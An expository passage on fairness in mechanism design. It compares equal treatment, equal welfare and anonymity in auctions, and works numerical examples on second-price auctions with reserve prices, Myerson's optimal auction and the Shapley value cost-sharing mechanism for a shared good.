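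Governments that auction radio spectrum or development rights have practical reasons to treat bidders equally. Kazumura and colleagues note that favouring particular firms in such sales is impermissible and likely to attract criticism. The law sometimes requires impartiality as well. Deb and Pai cite the US Supreme Court case *Adarand Constructors v. Pena* (1995) as a successful challenge to a design that favoured particular groups. They also cite California's Proposition 209 and Michigan's Proposal 2, which prohibit favoured treatment by race, sex or ethnicity in government procurement. Tzamos and Wilkens (2014), in *The Value of Knowing Your Enemy*, note that discrimination may be impossible to enforce even where it is legal. For example, a website can't reliably charge companies a higher price if it can't verify who its customers are.

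Kazumura and colleagues also argue that equal treatment is easier to test than efficiency, citing the lawsuits as evidence. A single pair of equal bids with unequal results proves a violation. But this test misses a great deal of bias. It would never catch the thresholds x + 1 and x + 2, for example, because every tie under that rule leaves both bidders with nothing. To expose the bias, an auditor would have to compare one auction with another in which the bidders have exchanged bids.

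Even so, the weak condition can rule out many mechanisms when combined with others. Kazumura and colleagues study sales of several different objects to people who each want one, and whose willingness to pay may depend on how much money they have left. They also require individual rationality, no positive transfers and the sale of every object. The only truthful mechanism that meets these requirements and gives equals equal welfare charges the lowest market-clearing prices, and it is efficient. If each value is instead a fixed sum of money, as it is for the painting and the lectures, other mechanisms also qualify.

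### Equal bids, unequal claims

The main objection is that people who make equal bids aren't necessarily equals. Moulin (2016), in *Fair Division of Manna*, qualifies the maxim by saying that the treatment of equals and unequals should follow the *relevant* similarities and differences. Differences that people aren't responsible for may call for compensation, and those they are may call for reward or penalty. The standard model avoids the question by assuming that people are fully responsible for their preferences, that preferences reflect no needs, and that the resources are common property.

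Each assumption can fail. If a will leaves half of a painting to one heir and a quarter to each of two others, the heirs have unequal rights even when their bids are equal. Moulin similarly contrasts division in proportion to objective claims, which is a leading solution when people have such claims, with division in proportion to what people want, which has no special standing.

People who bid the same amount may have different needs, because a bid also depends on wealth. For example, two people may both bid 100 for a medical treatment that would save one of them from serious illness but barely help the other, who is much richer. Huesmann and Wambach (2025) review earlier work on this problem in *When Money Shouldn't Buy*. Weitzman argued in 1977 that prices allocate goods badly if willingness to pay doesn't reflect need, and Condorelli showed in 2013 that non-market mechanisms can be best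 if the two are negatively correlated.

Huesmann and Wambach propose a different condition, *discrimination-freeness*, which requires that wealth have no effect on who gets what. It restricts only the allocation of goods, whereas anonymity usually covers the whole outcome. A second-price auction with no bias in its rules can easily violate it. (The term has another use. Chen and Knyazev (2025), in *Optimal Discrimination-free Auctions*, study auctions that Kazumura and colleagues describe as anonymous.)

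Prices can satisfy discrimination-freeness if wealth inequality is low enough. Suppose people who would benefit greatly from a school place would pay between 60 and 90 for it, depending on their wealth, and people who would benefit little would pay between 10 and 30. A price of 45 then selects people by benefit alone. If inequality is greater, so that some rich people would pay 70 for a small benefit, no price works, because any price that the poorest people with a large benefit would pay also admits some rich people with a small one. Huesmann and Wambach prove that when inequality is high, banning payments is no more restrictive than requiring wealth not to matter. They also find that prices can't select people by benefit alone if benefits vary continuously, since at some intermediate benefit, whether people pay depends on their wealth.

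If the designer can verify a relevant difference between people, they can limit the equal treatment requirement to people who are alike in that respect. The student discount on the file then meets this requirement because all students face the same price, but someone must defend the choice of categories. In *Fair Production and Allocation of an Excludable Nonrival Good*, Maniquet and Sprumont (2004) instead compare people with different preferences. They measure a person's welfare by the amount of the shared good that, if free, would be exactly as good for that person as what they actually get. Someone who pays for ten lectures but would be just as happy with six free ones has a welfare of six.

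Deb and Pai raise the opposite worry, that impartial rules do little to stop a seller who wants to discriminate. They study sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bid above a minimum wins and payments depend only on the bids. Bidders needn't bid truthfully, and the seller knows how each one's value is likely to be distributed. The same bid can then cost two people different amounts on average, because they face different rivals. For example, a bonus for anyone whose rivals bid high goes more often to a weak bidder, whose rivals are strong. By designing payments that exploit this difference, the seller can achieve almost any discriminatory outcome that explicitly biased rules would allow.

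Deb and Pai find that simple additional restrictions, such as forbidding the auction to charge or subsidise losers, constrain the seller. Individual rationality and no positive transfers already rule out both practices in the mechanisms considered here.

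## What do the axioms leave when only one bidder can win?

If two people each bid 10 for a painting, equal treatment requires that both win or both lose. There is only one painting, so both lose. Ashlagi and Serizawa (2012), in *Characterizing Vickrey allocation rule by anonymity*, point out that no rule can give equal bids identical outcomes if there are fewer objects than bidders and the seller must always sell every object.

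A seller willing to keep the painting can still satisfy equal treatment, for example by holding a second-price auction and withdrawing the painting whenever the two highest bids are equal. Wakabayashi, Sakai and Shinozaki (2025), in *Strategy-proof rules in object allocation problems with hard budget constraints*, describe another rule, under which the winner must beat the highest rival bid by at least a margin ε and pays that rival bid plus ε. With a margin of 1 and bids of 10, 8 and 6, the first bidder wins and pays 9. With bids of 10, 9.5 and 6, nobody wins.

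Most authors want the seller to be able to sell at a tie, so they require equal welfare for equals instead. This lets the seller choose between tied bidders as long as the winner gains nothing. Suppose from now on that the mechanism is truthful and satisfies individual rationality and no positive transfers. The seller keeps what the winner pays, so the payments don't have to balance.

### No threshold below the highest rival bid

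For one object, such a mechanism gives equals equal welfare if and only if every threshold is at least the highest rival bid:

t_i(b_-i) ≥ max{b_j : j ≠ i} for every bidder i and every list b_-i.

The reasoning that ruled out envy for a single painting also rules out any threshold below another bidder's bid. If bidder j bids 10 and bidder i's threshold is 7, i could match j's bid and gain 3, while j would get nothing.

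Conversely, if every threshold satisfies the bound, each tied bidder faces a threshold at least as high as their own bid, so none of them can gain.

It follows that nobody can win against a higher bid, and that a bidder can win against an equal bid only by paying the full amount of their own. The painting therefore goes to a highest bidder or stays with the seller. Wakabayashi and colleagues split efficiency into two parts: the seller always sells, and no reallocation could improve the outcome while the number of objects sold stays the same. They prove that the second part follows from even a very weak fairness condition, that a loser never envies a winner with the same preferences.

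The bound does depend on the rule that the mechanism never pays a bidder. Basu and Mukherjee (2018), in *Characterization of Vickrey auction with reserve price for multiple objects*, give a counterexample with two bidders, which works as follows for bids of at least 1:

- Bidder 1's threshold is bidder 2's bid plus 1, and bidder 1 always receives a lump sum equal to bidder 2's bid.
- Bidder 2's threshold is bidder 1's bid minus 1, and bidder 2 always receives a lump sum of that same amount.

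If both bid 10, bidder 2 wins, pays 9 and receives 9, for a gain of 10. Bidder 1 loses but receives a lump sum of 10, so their gains are equal. If bidder 1 instead bids 10.5, bidder 2 still wins with the lower bid. The seller pays the lump sum that compensates bidder 1 for losing.

### Reserve prices

Any threshold that respects the bound has the form

t_i(b_-i) = max{highest rival bid, r_i(b_-i)},

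where r_i is a reserve price for bidder i that may depend on the others' bids. So every mechanism that gives equals equal welfare is a second-price auction with some system of reserves. In the simplest system, all bidders face the same fixed reserve. Basu and Mukherjee cite evidence that William P. Brown, a New York stamp dealer, was already running such auctions in 1897.

The seller can also set a different reserve for each bidder. Suppose a museum's reserve is 5 and a collector's is 20. If the museum bids 12 and the collector bids 8, the museum wins and pays 8. If the collector instead bids 15, nobody wins, because the collector's bid is below the collector's reserve and the museum's bid is below the collector's.

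The painting goes unsold even though the museum has met its own reserve, which may seem wasteful. The seller could instead discard every bid below its bidder's reserve and hold the auction among the rest, but that would violate equal welfare for equals. The museum would win with its bid of 12 and pay 5. If it had bid 15, it would still have paid 5, for a gain of 10, while the collector would have got nothing for the same bid. A personal reserve may prevent a sale, but it is acceptable only if it never causes the painting to go to a lower bidder.

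Personal reserves are still discriminatory. If the other party bids zero, the museum can have the painting for 5, while the collector has to pay 20. Equal welfare allows this because the two bidders' welfare is equal whenever their bids tie. Consumer sovereignty also allows it, because both reserves are finite. Anonymity rules out these reserves because it requires the museum and the collector to face the same threshold when they exchange bids.

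Anonymity permits an infinite reserve for everyone, which means never selling, but consumer sovereignty excludes it.

Anonymity and consumer sovereignty together still allow the reserve to depend on the bids. In an example from Basu and Mukherjee, each bidder's threshold is the highest rival bid if that is at most 10, and otherwise the larger of that bid and 20. With bids of 15, 8 and 7, the first bidder wins and pays 8. If the second bidder raises their bid to 11, they still lose, but the first bidder's threshold rises to 20 and nobody wins.

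*Non-bossiness* forbids this by requiring that a bidder who changes whether someone else wins must also change whether they themselves win. Basu and Mukherjee prove that if we add this condition to anonymity and consumer sovereignty, only second-price auctions with the same fixed reserve for every bidder remain.

To prove this for two bidders, let t be their common threshold function and let r = t(0). If bidder 1 bids b and bidder 2 bids less than b, bidder 2 loses, because no one can win against a higher bid. By non-bossiness, bidder 2's exact bid below b can't affect whether bidder 1 wins. When bidder 2 bids zero, bidder 1 wins if b is above r and loses if b is below r. The same must then be true when bidder 2 bids any x below b, so t(x) = max{x, r}.

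Non-bossiness also rules out the personal reserves in the museum example. When the museum bids 12 and the collector bids 15, nobody wins. If the collector lowers their bid to 8, they still lose, but the museum wins.

### When the seller must always sell

If the seller must always sell the painting, no reserve is possible, and the second-price auction is the only mechanism left. Suppose the highest rival bid is 8 but the first bidder's threshold is 9. If the first bidder bids 8.5, they lose. The other bidders have bid 8 or less, so they lose too, because nobody can win against a higher bid. The painting then stays unsold, which contradicts the requirement that it always sells. The same argument applies to any threshold above the highest rival bid, whether finite or infinite. Each threshold must therefore equal the highest rival bid, and the designer can choose only how to break ties.

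Consumer sovereignty follows from this argument without being assumed, because the highest rival bid is always finite. So does efficiency, because the bidder with the highest value always gets the painting. In *An equity characterization of second price auctions*, Sakai (2013) proves the uniqueness result for a wider class of preferences, in which a person's willingness to pay may depend on how much money they have left.

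Kazumura and colleagues defend the requirement to sell by pointing out that governments often can't commit to a reserve price. If nobody meets the reserve for a spectrum licence, for instance, the government tends to offer it again later. The requirement is much less attractive to a private seller. Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* gives an example with a single bidder whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A seller who must always sell has to accept a price of zero, while one who refuses to sell below 50 earns 25 on average.

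Always selling can also conflict with equal welfare if bidders have fixed budgets. Suppose two people each value the painting at 100 but can pay at most 10. Whoever wins gains at least 90, while the other gets nothing. No tie-breaking rule makes them equally well off, so the seller must keep the painting. Wakabayashi and colleagues show that in such cases the threshold must be strictly above the highest rival bid, where a bid now means the smaller of a person's value and budget. Their rule with the margin ε satisfies this condition. A smaller margin leaves the painting unsold less often, but it can't be zero.

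### The auction that maximises expected revenue

A seller who knows something about the bidders may want to favour one of them. Suppose the bidders' values are independent, with bidder 1's equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and bidder 2's equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. The painting is worth nothing to the seller.

Myerson's solution gives each bidder a priority level that depends on their bid and on the distribution of their value. If a single bidder's value is uniform between 0 and B, the seller makes a sale at price p with probability q = 1 − p/B, and the expected revenue is pq = Bq(1 − q). As the seller lowers the price to raise q, expected revenue changes with respect to q at the rate B(1 − 2q), which equals 2p − B. The priority of a bid b is this marginal revenue at a price of b, which is 2b − B.

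The seller maximises expected revenue by giving the painting to the bidder with the highest priority, or keeping it if both priorities are negative. Here the priorities are 2b_1 − 1 and 2b_2 − 2. A winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, so the thresholds are

t_1 = max{0.5, b_2 − 0.5} and t_2 = max{1, b_1 + 0.5}.

Bidder 1 has a lower reserve and a head start of 0.5. With bids of 0.8 and 1.2, the priorities are 0.6 and 0.4, so bidder 1 wins despite bidding less, and pays 0.7. If both bid 0.8, bidder 1 wins at a price of 0.5 and gains 0.3 while bidder 2 gets nothing, which violates equal welfare for equals.

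Myerson explains that the discrimination discourages the stronger bidder from understating a high value. In an ordinary second-price auction, bidder 2 would often win cheaply with a value of 1.9, because bidder 1 never bids more than 1. Giving bidder 1 a head start raises the price bidder 2 has to pay.

Equal welfare rules out the head start but permits the unequal reserves. The seller could keep reserves of 0.5 and 1 by using the thresholds max{0.5, b_2} for bidder 1 and max{1, b_1} for bidder 2. With bids of 0.8 and 1.2, bidder 2 would win and pay 1. With bids of 0.8 and 0.9, the painting would stay unsold, whereas Myerson's auction would sell it to bidder 1 for 0.5.

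The conflict disappears if the seller has the same beliefs about all the bidders. If every value is uniform between 0 and 100, a bidder who bids b has priority 2b − 100, so the highest bidder always has the highest priority. The best auction is then a second-price auction with a common reserve of 50, which is anonymous in welfare. With two bidders, it leaves the painting unsold with probability 1/4, because each has a one-half chance of valuing it below 50.

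### Several identical objects

Ashlagi and Serizawa study a seller who must sell all of m identical objects, such as copies of a print, when there are more than m bidders and each wants at most one. The generalised second-price auction gives the objects to the m highest bidders, who each pay the highest losing bid. For example, with three objects and bids of 5, 3, 7, 5, 2 and 3, the bidders at 7, 5 and 5 win and each pays 3.

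Ashlagi and Serizawa prove that this is the only truthful and individually rational mechanism that satisfies the welfare version of anonymity, apart from the tie-breaking rule. Their main step shows that the objects must go to the highest bidders. We can follow the argument with two objects and bids of 9, 7 and 4.

Suppose first that the bidder at 9 loses and the other two win. If the first bidder lowers their bid to 7, they still lose and gain nothing. The second bidder has the same bid and must also gain nothing, so they either lose or pay the full 7. Suppose they win and pay 7. If they raised their bid to 9, they would still pay 7 and gain 2. But the bids would then be 7, 9 and 4, which is the original list with the first two exchanged. Anonymity gives the second bidder the gain that the first had originally, which was zero. This contradicts the gain of 2, so the second bidder must lose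 at the tie. Two of the three bidders then lose, so the seller can't sell both objects.

Suppose instead that the bidder at 7 loses. If the third bidder raises their bid from 4 to 7, they still win and pay at most 4, so they gain at least 3. The second bidder also bids 7 and must gain as much, so the second bidder wins and the first, at 9, loses. By the previous argument, if the first bidder then lowers their bid to 7, all three bidders must lose and the seller sells nothing.

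With more objects, Ashlagi and Serizawa repeat these two moves, each time adding another bidder to the group with the same bid, until the group is too large for all its members to win.

This proof uses anonymity, not just equal welfare for equals. The difference didn't matter for a single painting, because one person's win shut out everyone else. With two objects, two tied bidders can both win and gain equally, so equal welfare for equals no longer rules out some forms of favouritism. Kazumura and colleagues note that many other mechanisms for identical objects satisfy it.

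### Different objects

If the objects differ, the natural generalisation charges the lowest market-clearing prices. Suppose a seller offers paintings A and B to three people:

| Bidder | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |

At prices of 5 for A and 4 for B, the first bidder prefers A, the second prefers B, and the third is content to buy nothing. If either price were any lower, the third bidder would want that painting, and three people would compete for two paintings. The lowest market-clearing prices are therefore 5 and 4.

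Kazumura and colleagues prove that only this mechanism gives equals equal welfare, but their theorem requires the seller to allow for every way in which willingness to pay might depend on money. This requirement makes the fairness condition much stronger. Equal welfare has consequences only when two bidders have identical preferences, so the proof changes one bidder's preferences at a time until two of them match. It relies on an unusual type of bidder, who would pay more for B than for A when they have neither but who, after buying A at a low price, wouldn't exchange it for B even if B were free. No bidder with fixed money values behaves this way. The proof is long, and Kazumura and colleagues say they have no intuitive explanation for the result.

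They also show that each of the five conditions is necessary, by giving a different mechanism that satisfies the other four:

| Condition dropped | A mechanism that then qualifies |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Charge the highest market-clearing prices |
| Individual rationality | Charge the lowest market-clearing prices, plus the same participation fee for everyone |
| Equal welfare for equals | Let one bidder take their favourite object free, then sell the rest at the lowest market-clearing prices |
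| Selling every object | Never sell anything |
| No positive transfers | Charge the lowest market-clearing prices, but pay everyone the same participation subsidy |

Uniqueness also depends on the objects and on the preferences the seller considers possible. In the next table, the seller must sell every object, and each bidder can get at most one. "Any" means that a bidder's willingness to pay may depend in any way on the money they have left.

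| Objects | Preferences | Is the mechanism unique under equal welfare? | Under anonymity in welfare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Fixed values | Yes | Yes |
| One | Any | Yes | Yes |
| Identical | Fixed values | No | Yes |
| Identical | Any | No | No |
| Different | Fixed values | No | No |
| Different | Any | Yes | Yes |

Kazumura and colleagues credit the discovery of the failures under anonymity to a 2014 paper by Adachi for identical objects and a 2016 paper by Tierney for different ones. Both papers restore uniqueness by adding a continuity condition. Ashlagi and Serizawa had conjectured that their theorem would extend to different objects, including cases where one person can buy several. Tierney's examples show that it doesn't when each person gets at most one object and has fixed values.

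Uniqueness under equal welfare also fails if the seller knows that the objects are normal goods, meaning people would pay more for them if they had more money. This is realistic for licences or houses, so the uniqueness theorem suits a seller who can't rule out even strange preferences. However, Kazumura and colleagues cite their earlier theorem, which holds more widely, including when values are fixed. Among all mechanisms that meet the five conditions, the one with the lowest market-clearing prices collects the most revenue for every list of preferences.

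### A fairness condition that nearly eliminates trade

Some fairness conditions do not lead to the second-price auction. *Egalitarian-equivalence*, which Pazner and Schmeidler introduced in 1978, requires that for each list of bids there is one reference outcome that every bidder finds exactly as good as their own. The reference outcome is a payment, with or without the painting, and no bidder has to receive that outcome.

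With bids of 10, 8 and 6, a truthful mechanism that satisfies this condition can't sell the painting. Suppose the first bidder wins and pays less than 10. A reference outcome without the painting would be worth the same to everyone, but the winner has gained something and the losers haven't. The reference outcome must therefore be the painting at some price q. A loser gains nothing, so they find this outcome equally good only if they value the painting at q. But one loser values it at 8 and the other at 6. If the first bidder wins and pays exactly 10, we can raise their bid to 11. They still pay 10 but now gain something, which leads to the same contradiction. The other two bidders can't win either, for the same reason.

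With bids of 10, 8 and 8, the seller can sell the painting to the first bidder for 8, and the reference outcome is the painting at that price. *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* proves a general version for m identical objects. The seller can sell only if all the bids ranked (m + 1)-th or lower are equal, and the price must equal those bids. If values vary continuously, this condition almost never holds with three bidders and one painting. But if there is only one more bidder than there are objects, only one bid ranks that low, so the condition always holds. The second-price auction is therefore egalitarian-equivalent with two bidders and one painting.

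Giving up truthfulness helps only a little. The same paper shows that an efficient and egalitarian-equivalent mechanism must charge each winner their own bid whenever the bids ranked (m + 1)-th or lower differ, which encourages bidders to underbid. Some of these mechanisms satisfy *non-obvious manipulability*, a weaker condition under which lying can't improve a bidder's best or worst possible result. They satisfy it because a truthful bidder might get an object for almost nothing, when the bids ranked (m + 1)-th or lower are all equal and close to zero.

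## Which mechanisms survive when many people can share the good at a fixed cost?

A seller who keeps the money from a painting can choose among many reserve prices and still give equals equal welfare. The designer has much less freedom with the recorded lectures if payments must add up to exactly the lectures' cost of 1, because one person in a given group of winners can then pay more only if another pays less. Only one truthful mechanism satisfies exact budget balance, equal treatment, consumer sovereignty and a rule for ties.

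### Equal shares for the largest willing group

The *Shapley value mechanism* serves the largest group whose members will each pay an equal share of the cost. It finds this group as follows:

1. Offer the lectures to all n people at a price of 1/n.
2. Remove everyone who bids less than the price.
3. If k people remain, set the price at 1/k and return to step 2. Stop when everyone who remains accepts the price, or when nobody remains.

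Suppose four people bid 0.9, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. At a price of 1/4, the fourth person drops out. The price for the other three rises to 1/3, which they all accept, so they get the lectures and pay 1/3 each.

If the third person had bid slightly less, at 0.3, they would have dropped out when the price reached 1/3. The price would then have risen to 1/2, which is too much for the second person, and finally to 1, which is too much for the first. Nobody would have got the lectures, even though the four bids add up to 1.85.

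There is always a single largest group whose members would all accept an equal share of the cost. Massó and colleagues, who call the mechanism "equal cost sharing with maximal participation", show that if two groups would each accept an equal split among their own members, the two groups combined would too. The combined group is at least as large as either one, so nobody's share rises.

To write down the thresholds, let f_i be the number of other people who would get the lectures if bidder i bid 1. This is the largest number k, possibly zero, such that at least k of the others bid at least 1/(k + 1). Bidder i's threshold is then

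t_i(b_-i) = 1/(f_i + 1).

| Bid | f_i | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1/3 | Wins, gains about 0.57 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 1/3 | Wins, gains about 0.12 |
| 0.35 | 2 | 1/3 | Wins, gains about 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1/4 | Loses |

The fourth person faces a lower threshold than the others because a fourth member would reduce everyone's share. They could join by bidding 1/4, but would then pay 0.05 more than the lectures are worth to them. The first person can't reduce the price by bidding less than 0.9, because the price depends only on how many people take part. In general, f_i depends only on the others' bids, so the mechanism is truthful.

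The name comes from the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory in which each person pays the extra cost of adding them to the group, averaged over every order in which the members could arrive. For the lectures, whoever arrives first adds a cost of 1 and the rest add nothing. Each of k people arrives first in 1/k of the orders, so each pays 1/k. Gailmard and Palfrey (2005) call the same mechanism serial cost sharing.

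Moulin and Shenker show that a simple game leads to the same outcome. Each person says only whether they want the lectures, and those who say yes split the cost equally. With values of 0.9, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, it is an equilibrium for the first three to say yes and the fourth to say no, since nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. Everyone saying no is also an equilibrium, because anyone who switched to yes would pay the full cost of 1. But the first three would all gain by switching to yes together, and the mechanism selects the equilibrium in which they say yes.

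### The uniqueness theorem

For a single list of bids, even the no-envy condition does not determine how many people to serve. But a truthful mechanism needs prices that are consistent across all lists, and Dobzinski and colleagues found that only one system of prices meets this requirement.

Their theorem shows that the Shapley value mechanism is the only deterministic, truthful mechanism with individual rationality, no positive transfers and exact budget balance that also satisfies equal treatment, consumer sovereignty and upper semi-continuity.

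The mechanism clearly has these last three properties. People with equal bids stay or leave together and pay the same price. Anyone who bids at least 1 gets in, whatever the others do. A bid exactly equal to the price counts as accepting it. Showing that no other mechanism qualifies is harder.

### Working down from bids of 1

Consumer sovereignty, budget balance and no positive transfers together imply that every threshold is at most 1, and the proof starts from this bound. Under upper semi-continuity, someone who bids exactly 1 wins even if their threshold is 1, so a bid of 1 always wins.

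We can now work out the other thresholds, starting with the case where everyone bids 1. Suppose there are three people and we want the first person's threshold when the others bid 0.6 and 0.2.

- *Bids of 1, 1 and 1.* All three people win. Equal treatment makes them pay the same price, and budget balance makes that price 1/3. Anyone whose two rivals both bid 1 therefore has a threshold of 1/3.
- *Bids of 1, 1 and 0.2.* The third person's threshold is 1/3, so they lose. The other two win and pay 1/2 each. Anyone whose rivals bid 1 and 0.2 therefore has a threshold of 1/2.
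- *Bids of 1, 1 and 0.6.* The third person's threshold is again 1/3, so this time they win and pay 1/3. The other two split the remaining 2/3 equally. Anyone whose rivals bid 1 and 0.6 therefore has a threshold of 1/3.
- *Bids of 1, 0.6 and 0.2.* The second person's rivals bid 1 and 0.2, so the second person's threshold is 1/2, and they win and pay 1/2. The third person's rivals bid 1 and 0.6, so the third person's threshold is 1/3, and they lose. The first person wins and must pay the remaining 1/2.

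The first person's threshold is therefore 1/2 when the others bid 0.6 and 0.2. We found it by supposing that the first person bids 1, but because the mechanism is truthful, the threshold is the same whatever they bid.

The general proof is by induction on the number of a bidder's rivals who bid exactly 1, starting at n − 1 and going down to 0. If all the rivals bid 1, the threshold is 1/n, by the same reasoning as for three people.

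For the induction step, let i be a bidder whose rivals don't all bid 1. Suppose that a bidder's threshold matches the Shapley value mechanism's whenever they have more rivals bidding exactly 1 than i has. Now let i bid 1. Let S be the set of s people, including i, who bid exactly 1, and let R be the set of r people the Shapley value mechanism would serve. R includes everyone in S.

Everyone in S wins, because a bid of 1 always wins, and equal treatment makes them all pay the same price p. Each person outside S has i as a rival, and so has one more rival who bids exactly 1 than i has. We therefore already know this person's threshold. If they belong to R, they win and pay 1/r, and by upper semi-continuity they win even if they bid exactly 1/r. If they don't belong to R, their threshold is above their bid, so they lose.

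The mechanism thus serves exactly the group R. Budget balance requires

s·p + (r − s)/r = 1,

which gives p = 1/r. This is the price that i pays after bidding 1, so it is i's threshold, and it matches the Shapley value mechanism's.

The same argument covers bids above 1. Someone who bids 1.5 is outside S because they don't bid exactly 1, so we already know their threshold. For example, if the bids are 1 and 1.5, the second person's only rival bids 1, so the second person pays 1/2. The first person then pays the other 1/2.

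The proof uses equal treatment only to compare people who bid exactly 1. All these people win, so if they have equal gains they must pay equal prices. Equal welfare for equals would therefore be enough to prove the theorem. The distinction between equal treatment and equal welfare mattered for the painting because two tied bidders couldn't both win it.

### What each condition excludes

If we drop any one of the conditions, other mechanisms qualify. Two people are enough to show this.

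| Condition dropped | Rule that then qualifies | Bids | Result | Shapley value mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | The first person pays 2/3 and the second 1/3 if both accept; otherwise, anyone who bids at least 1 pays the full cost alone | 1 and 1 | Payments of 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 each |
| Consumer sovereignty | Both pay 1/2 if both accept; otherwise, nobody gets the lectures | 2 and 0.1 | Nobody gets in | The first person pays 1 |
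| Upper semi-continuity | The Shapley value mechanism, except that a bid must exceed the price | 0.9 and 0.5 | Nobody gets in | 1/2 each |
| Budget balance | The VCG rule | 0.7 and 0.6 | Payments of 0.4 and 0.3 | 1/2 each |
| Truthfulness | Both get in if the bids total at least 1, and pay in proportion to their bids | 0.7 and 0.6 | Payments of about 0.54 and 0.46 | 1/2 each |

Without equal treatment, a designer can set unequal shares in advance. Ohseto (2000), in *Design of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, studies rules that fix a list of shares for each possible group and serve the largest group whose members all accept. These are exactly the truthful and individually rational mechanisms that satisfy *access independence* and *demand monotonicity*. Access independence lets each person get in or stay out, whatever the others want. Demand monotonicity requires that nobody lose access when no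 bid falls, and that the group served stay the same when no member lowers their bid and no outsider raises theirs.

Demand monotonicity excludes some strange rules. Massó and colleagues describe one in which nobody gets the lectures if the first person bids less than 1. If the first person bids at least 1 but less than 2, they pay the full cost of 1 and the second person gets in free. If the first person bids 2 or more, they still pay 1, but the second person can't get in. The rule is truthful and balances its budget, yet it shuts the second person out when the first person's bid rises to 2 or more, which saves nobody any money. Massó and colleagues also quote Dobzinski and colleagues, who call equal treatment "admittedly strong" and suggest characterising the mechanisms that remain without it as a research problem.

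The rule without consumer sovereignty gives every person a veto. It serves all n people at a price of 1/n each if they all accept, and otherwise serves nobody. With bids of 0.9, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, the fourth person won't pay 1/4, so nobody gets the lectures. The first person can't change this, however high they bid. The rule still treats equals equally, because it always treats everyone alike.

Upper semi-continuity matters only when somebody's bid exactly equals one of the possible prices 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/n. To see why, we can repeat the induction with bids of 2 in place of bids of 1. A bid of 2 wins under any tie-breaking rule, because no threshold is above 1. If no bid equals a possible price, no one bids exactly their threshold, and the rest of the proof works as before. When a bid does equal a possible price, the rule for ties can affect other people too. In the table's example,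 the second person bids exactly 1/2 and loses, so the first person, who bids 0.9, has no one to share the cost with and also loses.

Forbidding deficits rules out the VCG rule but doesn't restore uniqueness. The lecturer could run the Shapley value mechanism as if the lectures cost 1.2 and keep the extra 0.2. The surplus can also depend on the bids. In a two-person example from Massó and colleagues, each person's threshold is 1/2 if the other bids more than 1/2, and 1 + ε − 2εx otherwise, where x is the other's bid and ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.1 and the other person bids 0.25, the threshold is 1.05. This rule satisfies all the conditions except exact budget balance.

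The proportional rule in the last row of the table resembles a pledge drive. People pledge money, the project goes ahead if the pledges reach its cost, and the organiser returns any excess in proportion to the pledges. Gailmard and Palfrey call this type of rule "voluntary cost sharing with proportional rebates" and note that such schemes are a basic way for charities to fund public goods. If everyone were honest, the rule would be efficient, because it would serve everyone whenever the total value was at least 1.

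But people have a strong incentive to understate their values. With values of 0.9, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, the first person pays 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, if everyone is honest. The other three pledges add up to 1, which covers the cost, so the first person could pledge nothing and get the lectures free. If the others reasoned the same way, the pledges could fall short of the cost and nobody would get the lectures.

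The theorem also depends on individual rationality. Without it, the lecturer could enrol all n people at 1/n each, whatever they bid. This rule satisfies the other conditions but charges some people more than the lectures are worth to them.

### Earlier characterisations

The mechanism predates the theorem. Moulin (1994), in *Serial Cost-Sharing of Excludable Public Goods*, considered goods that a group can produce in any quantity at a convex cost, meaning that each additional unit costs at least as much as the last. Hours of lectures are an example if each extra hour takes more preparation than the one before.

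If the producer can't exclude anyone, the group can use what Moulin calls the *conservative equal costs* mechanism. Each person says how much of the good they want. The group then produces the smallest amount requested and splits its cost equally. Moulin proved that this is the only anonymous mechanism that people would join voluntarily and that neither individuals nor groups can manipulate. When the good comes in a single unit, the mechanism becomes the rule that gives everyone a veto.

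For excludable goods, Moulin found the serial mechanism, which has the same three properties and which everyone weakly prefers to conservative equal costs. For a single unit, it is the Shapley value mechanism. In the four-person example, it lets the first three share the lectures, while the fourth gets nothing under either mechanism. If all four had bid at least 1/4, the two mechanisms would have given the same result.

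Exclusion has an advantage even when shares are unequal. Ohseto shows that if a group can't exclude anyone from a project, a truthful and individually rational mechanism must fix everyone's share in advance and give each person a veto, unless it always builds the project or never does. For any such mechanism, some mechanism with exclusion is at least as good for everyone and sometimes better.

These results don't show that the serial mechanism is the only reasonable choice when exclusion is possible. Deb and Razzolini (1999), in *Voluntary cost sharing for an excludable public project*, characterised the serial mechanism in several ways for a single project. They also proved that any truthful and voluntary cost-sharing rule charges all users the same price. Their voluntariness condition must be stronger than individual rationality as defined here, because the rule with shares of 2/3 and 1/3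 is truthful, individually rational and budget-balanced but charges two different prices.

The theorem of Dobzinski and colleagues needs only ordinary individual rationality, and it requires equal prices only for people with equal bids. It follows from the theorem that all users pay the same price. The theorem assumes neither free entry nor demand monotonicity, two conditions that Massó and colleagues trace to Deb and Razzolini. The Shapley value mechanism satisfies free entry because it admits anyone who would pay more than the current price, since adding them could only reduce the others' shares. It satisfies demand monotonicity because higher bids never remove anyone from the largest group willing to share the cost.

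The theorem that Moulin and Shenker restate, about budget-balanced mechanisms that resist manipulation by groups, allows many cost-sharing formulas. For the lectures, a person's share can be anywhere from zero to the full cost, so a designer can use equal shares, the 2/3 and 1/3 split, or a priority order in which one person pays for everyone. Requiring equal treatment leaves only equal shares. The theorem of Dobzinski and colleagues relies more on equal treatment, because it assumes only that no individual can gain by lying. The resulting mechanism nevertheless withstands manipulation by groups.

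Dobzinski and colleagues use the fact that only one mechanism satisfies all the conditions to prove that no deterministic, truthful and budget-balanced mechanism with equal treatment has a smaller worst-case efficiency loss than that one. For k people, this loss grows like the harmonic number H_k. The uniqueness result assumes a fixed cost and doesn't carry over unchanged to goods whose cost depends on the number of users.

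### Equal treatment becomes anonymity

The number f_i depends on how much the others bid, not on who they are, and every bidder's threshold uses the same formula, so the Shapley value mechanism is anonymous. Equal treatment is weaker than anonymity in general, but here it leads to an anonymous mechanism.

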